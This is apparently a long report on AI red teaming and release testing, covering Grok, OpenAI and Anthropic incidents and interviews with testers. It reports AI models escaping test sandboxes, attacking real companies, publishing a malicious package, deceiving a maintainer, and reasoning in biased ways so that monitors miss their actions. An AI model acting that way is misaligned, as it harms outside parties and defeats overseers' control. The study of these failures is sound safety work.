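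The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI thanked the X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem, so the public did at least part of the monitoring.

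xAI's explanation covers what changed and how the company repaired it, but mentions no test of the update before it went live, and none of these reports describes one. That doesn't prove that there was none. Still, this kind of change is cheap to test. A developer can run the old and new versions privately on a few hundred real posts, some of them extremist, and compare the replies. A company that tests only new models would skip this step, because xAI had not changed the language model at all. It had changed the instructions.

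xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model. Musk, however, wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both may be partly right, since an instruction to match the tone of a post does harm only if the model will match an extremist's tone. If so, removing the instruction stops the harmful posts but leaves the model just as vulnerable to the next careless instruction.

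xAI was still adjusting the prompt three days later. Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, an entry on his software blog, records two additions. One told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other told it not to trust the web or X about its own identity, which was meant to fix what Willison calls "the Hitler surname problem".

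### Sexualised images, and what regulators did

In late December 2025, X users got a new Grok feature that could alter images and video, and they soon found that it would undress people in photographs on request. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users made millions of sexualised images without consent, mostly of women and girls. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

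X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Later that month, X announced location blocks for countries where such images are illegal, and it limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a briefing by the law firm RPC.

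Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that one question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The law therefore covers the release process as well as the resulting harm. Ofcom called the January restrictions a "welcome development" but kept the case open, and the UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

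Nine months later, Ofcom had not made even provisional findings. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had also discovered that some accounts without a confirmed adult age could see pornography on X, which the company fixed at once. That fault was not directly connected with Grok, but the fix shows that an investigation can change a product before the regulator reaches a verdict. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked in the UK.

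A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. The European Commission is also investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, an older law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Vergnolle argues that this law should have helped prevent the scandal, and that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules before writing more.

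Other cases have gone to court. In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, as *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. The same month xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that SpaceX deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety.

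The January restrictions did not solve the problem. In June 2026 Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarises the investigation, adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. Some of the images may have predated the restrictions, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of continuing production. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

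### Missed, overruled or permitted

A fault can reach users because nobody looked for it, because managers overruled someone who saw it, or because the company designed the product to permit it. The remedy depends on the cause. If nobody looked, a new test may be enough. If managers overruled a warning, the testers need more authority, or the managers need a better reason to listen. If the company wanted the behaviour, or was content to profit from it, more testing will document the behaviour without stopping it.

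None of the measurements for the ChatGPT update covered flattery. Testers partly noticed it, but the people responsible for the release relied on the measurements instead. I think overruling the testers was the more serious failure, since every set of tests has gaps and hands-on testing exists to catch problems that other tests miss.

The most likely explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts is that nobody checked for such behaviour beforehand. No report describes a warning that xAI ignored, and the company is unlikely to have knowingly risked a scandal days before launching a new model. This conclusion is tentative because xAI has disclosed so little. If one of its testers had objected, as some of OpenAI's did, outsiders would probably not know. Design also played some part, since someone at xAI had written the instruction that made Grok echo the posts around it, even if nobody intended it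 to echo neo-Nazis.

Of these incidents, the images are the most likely to have come from a product designed to permit the harm. Users could make them with a photograph and a plain request, without a jailbreak, and any tester asked to misuse a photo editor would have tried undressing someone within minutes. Oregon's attorney general says that the lack of safety measures "was considered a feature, not a bug". Musk's early conduct fits that reading, since according to Harrison Dupré he laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's user numbers. But no court has yet tested these allegations, and X has answered the lawsuits with a long statement on protecting children. xAI may instead have launched the feature in a hurry and never assessed the risk.

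Haste could explain the launch but not the company's response in the following weeks. Once the images were all over X, the company knew what its product did and could have switched off the editing of photographs of real people that day, much as it had paused Grok's replies in July. Restricting the tools to subscribers meant fewer people could misuse them and may have made offenders easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the images.

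### Where OpenAI tests now

OpenAI has separate procedures for bad behaviour and for severe danger. The ordinary release review, which the company changed in May 2025, covers flattery. Capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons fall under its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had revised that framework in April 2025, the same month as the flattering update.

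The framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal panel of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. To overrule a warning, leaders therefore have to reject a formal recommendation, which is harder than discounting a tester's unease.

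In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards when the models escaped their isolated environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accident exposed a gap at an earlier stage, and a review just before release could not have helped because no release was involved.

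In response, OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. There is some doubt about who does the work, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). On September 1, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

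OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. The table follows the detailed summary in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). "Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that flag dangerous requests or actions.

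| Stage | Use | Testing | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and experiments in isolated environments | Groups of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Tests for evading security limits, and replays of past coding sessions, before employees get access | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
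| External deployment | Customers and the public | Further safety evaluations and automated attacks, plus outside testers for the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

The main change is that testing now starts before public release. Models used by employees can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI now treats internal use as a deployment with its own risks. It monitors all use of frontier models during research and internal deployment, and considers warnings from the internal stage when deciding on public release. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse across accounts.

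This arrangement works better for a model that might hack its way out than for one that might flatter users. Employees who use a model mainly to write code are unlikely to find out how it answers a lonely person. To catch flattery, OpenAI still depends on its 2025 promises to test for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' judgement.

OpenAI's clearest evidence that the new controls work comes from one incident. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

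The monitoring worked on that occasion, but the isolation had failed again, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. It is also impossible to tell from one detected escape how many others went unnoticed. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which suggests that the weak point is the time people take to give the order. The company has since made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet.

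Other evidence concerns openness more than results. In September OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Like Microsoft's case counts, the six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring and adversarial audits. It discusses the shortcomings of each, including that a model may recognise when it is being given a fixed test.

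OpenAI has also invited four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. It named them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16.

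## Anthropic's 2026 safety tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its test records for similar incidents. It found four cases in which one of its Claude models had entered an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic runs such tests before releasing a model, partly to decide which safeguards the model needs.

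### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risks at an acceptable level.

Earlier versions of the policy tied test results to safeguards through AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, ordinary models had to meet the ASL-2 standard. Anthropic tested new models for more dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons or carrying out AI research autonomously. A model that crossed the threshold for any of these capabilities needed the stricter ASL-3 protections before it could be released.

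Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, weakened this commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public goals that Anthropic grades, and regular Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. In its announcement (2026), Anthropic presents these measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

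*Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that one reason for the change was that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than the company expected. A test may not show whether a model is dangerous or safe. The other reason was competition, because a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful companies. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called for a verifiable way for the whole field to slow down together, which would need governments as well as companies.

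An obvious objection is that Anthropic relaxed its promise just as it was becoming harder to keep. Every developer can also point to its competitors as a reason to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the Risk Reports as more candid than he expected. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* he also expects developers to reword their thresholds after crossing them, and wants them to honour the originals. A promise the company would not have kept had little value, so the new version may be more honest, though it relies more on disclosure and therefore on Anthropic's ability to judge its own models accurately.

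### Four exercises with an open connection

All four incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, a standard way to measure hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret information, called the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, gives the fullest account of the incidents.

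The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public use, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying model could do.

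| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked that company in four separate runs, downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
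| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a route to the internet early on | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |

The package stayed online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software for malware, which would have limited the damage. One of these systems leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the database.

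Anthropic began its search on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three of the incidents within a day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Among them, staff found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

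Routine checks missed these incidents, which is unsurprising given how rare they were. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six.

Other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In the OpenAI case, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed environment, whereas Anthropic's Claude models used a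 connection that someone had left open.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access as part of a separate test, so sealing the environment would not have been an option. The model invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, according to a related report listed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

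### Anthropic revises its judgement

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been misinformed and had "arguably reasonably" assumed that real systems were simulated. It also found it hopeful that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic had revised its view and found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

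The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the attack, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of the task.

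The researchers then edited the evidence in the transcript and replayed it from shortly before the decision to publish the package. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model wrote that the target might be real more often, up from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

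Opus 4.7 instead accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays from the original transcript, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, the figure fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases it only read, without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

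The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be mostly luck. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These experiments are better evidence than the models' own explanations, because the researchers could change one thing and see whether the behaviour changed. They are still limited, since the replays start partway through an attack, some use another Claude model to simulate the systems' responses, and AI graders did much of the scoring. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it, and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

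Some outside commentators thought less of this was new. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, had treated the OpenAI case as mainly a failure of containment, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the possibility of marketing, and points out that neither company's models would have hacked anything without a prompt. Proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents, and the models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, but nobody had asked them to attack these organisations. The replays also suggest that giving the models better information about their surroundings would often not have stopped them.

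### Why the release tests gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release alignment audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. Like OpenAI's checks before the flattering ChatGPT update, the audits covered only problems that someone had thought to include.

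During training, Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a faint warning, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without the exercises and now calls removing them a mistake.

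The choice resembles OpenAI's in April 2025, when the company gave more weight to users' favourable reactions than to testers' vague worry. Anthropic had somewhat more excuse, since a difference that small would normally be noise. A cautious reviewer might still have asked for more test runs before giving up a safety measure for convenience. In a later experiment, a version of the model with a broader set of such exercises showed much less biased reasoning than the released one.

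Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the incidents to its standard pre-release tests. In one, the model can get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, and Claude Opus 5 in 31%.

The improvement looks large partly because Mythos 5 was unusually bad; the older Opus 4.6 scored 21%. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only when they had stated, correctly, that the environment was fake.

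### Containing the tests

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. On August 31, it acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a program that monitors for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal exercises to more strongly isolated environments.

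Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar rules:

- Check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.
- Make sure that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look elsewhere.
- State which systems and actions are permitted, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
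- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it goes beyond the permitted limits.

The replays support the rule about stating limits, but they also show that a single reminder becomes less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted systems was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Some of these runs lasted more than 30 hours, so an instruction at the start can't replace isolation.

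Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, the new blocking program caught the behaviour reliably, but an existing monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A company would learn this only by attacking its own monitors, so adversarial testing applies to them too.

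Strictly speaking, the four exercises were dangerous-capability evaluations, not adversarial tests. They were dangerous because a capable agent had tools, an instruction to attack and a route to real systems. Adversarial tests of agents can combine the same three things, but not all red teaming does. For example, a tester who persuades a bank's chatbot to promise a refund puts nobody at risk, unless the chatbot can change accounts and the tester is using the live system.

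In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and at one point moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort covered its computing clusters, internal services and coding agents, but largely overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. Staff may have thought of the tests as a safeguard and so not considered that the tests needed protection too.

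A test isolated from the internet shows less about how a model behaves on the real internet. Anthropic still allows some evaluations with internet access, if it and the outside tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

The incidents also show that a test can reveal a fault its designers were not looking for, but only if somebody reads the results with that fault in mind. The exercises were meant to measure hacking skill, but the transcripts also contained evidence of how the models treat outsiders when a task becomes impossible. Nobody noticed this evidence for months. Anthropic started looking because of an accident at another company, and at first it interpreted what it found too generously. It helped that Anthropic had kept complete records and was willing to go back to them.

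### METR checks the August Risk Report

In the autumn, Anthropic's assessment of how much AI is speeding up its own research came under a different kind of check. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and repair its faults. Cotra (2026) summarises the latest policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses a threshold under that policy if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

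METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR issued an updated review.

In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

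In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself, but the public wording was misleading because it placed the company on the safe side of a line without disclosing how close that line was.

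METR made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, with much fuller access than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

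A range of 1.3 to 3 spans the threshold, which supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous. It also gives whoever chooses the wording a good deal of freedom. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest, as one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

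The access was nevertheless clearly better than METR had for its review of the same report's section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive.

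Shortly before METR published the assessment, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

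## What red teamers say about their own organisations

Most of what outsiders know about red teaming at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. They asked, among other things, what happens when testers find a fault, and several interviewees described managers who would have preferred them not to find it.

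### Seventeen interviews in China

The researchers, all at Syracuse University in the United States, recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first participants to suggest others. Participants had to have dealt with harmful content generated by AI. They excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories, because faults there could at worst damage cloth.

Ten of the 17 red teamers worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, and two combined university and government work. Some moderated content, three were engineers who did red teaming on top of their main job, and one was a product manager. The average age was 26, and only two were women. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience, and nobody had more than four years.

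The researchers used the first two interviews to refine the questions, so many of the study's counts are out of 15. The other interviews lasted 46 minutes on average and covered a typical working day, the choice of tests, the use of automated tools, relations with colleagues, and the strain of looking at harmful material. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

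### The working day and the list of risks

One tester at a technology company starts his day by reading about new models and threats. He then plans tests with colleagues, sets up an environment, attacks the system, and sends the relevant departments a report suggesting repairs. In several of these organisations, the same people did some of the attacking and some of the defence and repair, although in the textbook arrangement a separate "blue team" defends and repairs the system. An engineer working on a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said that her team divided up the app each day, attacked it part by part, and told the developers where to fix it.

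The red teamers' methods included flooding a model with data, asking it to play a role, and stripping a request of its context. One contractor did not have enough convincing misinformation to feed into a system, so he used ChatGPT to rewrite each example into many versions. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on existing ones, which participants called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

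University researchers mostly chose which risks to test from the literature and their own expertise. Red teamers in companies often followed a developer's hint, a client's wishes or a manager's checklist. One participant helped oversee a bot that comments on social media posts. He and three colleagues each had their own set of keywords, and they did not discuss anything beyond those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

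A chatbot could pass such a test and still give a frightened teenager terrible advice in inoffensive words. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which draws on past exercises and simulations, reports that the type of risk named in the instructions affected what testers elicited about as much as the choice of model did. A clean result therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

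Few participants used research on real users to decide what counted as harm. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave answers as different as teenagers, people who believe things easily, and "only consumers" of the company's own platform. One contractor's firm put particularly aggressive users on its red team, but such users are more useful for finding an attacker's tricks than for understanding who gets hurt. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem, based on interviews with 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. The way the interviewees defined risk led them to overlook the context, the kind of interaction and the particular user.

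### Resistance, inertia and mediocracy

Ren and colleagues name three obstacles to effective red teaming. One is organisational resistance, where an organisation refuses to make a substantial change that a finding requires. Late testing makes this more likely. In 11 interviews, people said red teaming began only after the software had been built, and in four they said it sometimes came just before release, when repairs are expensive and someone has already promised a release date.

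In the clearest example, a 22-year-old contractor and his colleagues got weather-forecasting software to produce invented reports of weather disasters. The leadership at first thought the reports might work as social media promotion. The team then got into the system behind the software and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix this because the flaw was in the architecture. The leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said. On the fifth day of a test, another contractor's boss hinted at the same preference, because a win for the defenders would avoid trouble later.

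Organisational inertia means that a red team finds little because its working conditions discourage a thorough search. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults that the training method suggests, and so run into the model's defences. The expert who tested the government chatbot recalled a manager telling the team to use their imaginations, since the engineers would already have blocked any attack documented online. Trying a few of those attacks would have been the easiest way to check this.

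The researchers use "organisational mediocracy" for cases where an organisation is willing to act but deals only with the worst harms, usually to satisfy a regulator. A participant at an e-commerce company said that violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single out her employer, so it put its shareholders first. She said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant company. By contrast, a company developing a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counsellor to step in when testers showed signs of distress, and regarded this as its duty.

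The testers' low status makes it harder for them to object. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who depends on a manager for the next contract can't easily insist on delaying a launch. At the e-commerce company, managers gradually moved the screening of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support.

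### How far the interviews can be trusted

The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist and of how they work, but not of how common they are. The evidence for each obstacle comes mainly from about three people. Recruiting through acquaintances may have brought in colleagues with the same grievances. The first two participants, for example, both tested for racial and religious bias in teams of eight. The participant who described testers running into the defences was a university researcher, so he may have been talking about other people's teams.

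These accounts also give only the testers' side. If the weather sensors were in live use, for example, the leaders had a good reason to stop the attack, whatever they felt about the result. A tester with less than a year in the job may have seen only one or two releases, and may not know whether the engineers later fixed a fault.

The researchers measured no safety outcome, which is the most serious gap for anyone asking whether stronger programmes make AI safer. They did not count faults before and after testing, or compare incidents at organisations with more and less resistance. Their recommendations to start red teaming earlier and involve users are sensible responses to what they heard, but they did not test either.

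Some of the findings probably apply outside China. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 mentioned that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Many described leaders pushing back when the work cost money or delayed a launch, and some practitioners feared that it was turning into box-ticking. Resistance and mediocracy therefore look fairly general, while lists of several thousand forbidden terms reflect China's content controls. The comparison is loose because only nine of the studies included participants from Asia and most concerned responsible AI in general.

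More encouragingly, the same review reports that studies from about 2023 onwards describe more specialist jobs and routine procedures, where earlier ones had found a few motivated individuals improvising. But this literature, too, consists mostly of interviews, and only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments, so it is much better evidence of how people experience the work than of what the work achieves.

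### The charge of "security theater"

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) applied the term to AI when governments and companies were first promoting red teaming as a main answer to the risks of chatbots. They examined six exercises and about a hundred research papers. The exercises included those for GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and the public event at DEF CON.

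All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers often gave so little detail about their fixes that outsiders could not tell whether they had worked. In some exercises, recruits had only 30 to 50 minutes for a task and tended to stick to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. The researchers warned that without clearer follow-up, red teaming could become "approval-stamping". They accepted that companies might be using red teaming effectively in private, but objected to presenting it as a solution to every risk.

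The absence of a blocked release is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found their cases through news stories and published reports, and a model that a red team had stopped would probably not have appeared in either. Repairing a model is also often better than abandoning it. All six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, so they cannot show how companies handle findings now.

Their point about incentives has held up better. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants the release, while an outside team may recommend blocking it but has no power to do so. The contractors in China ran into this problem. OpenAI's testers faced a milder version when their unease about the flattering ChatGPT update did not stop its release.

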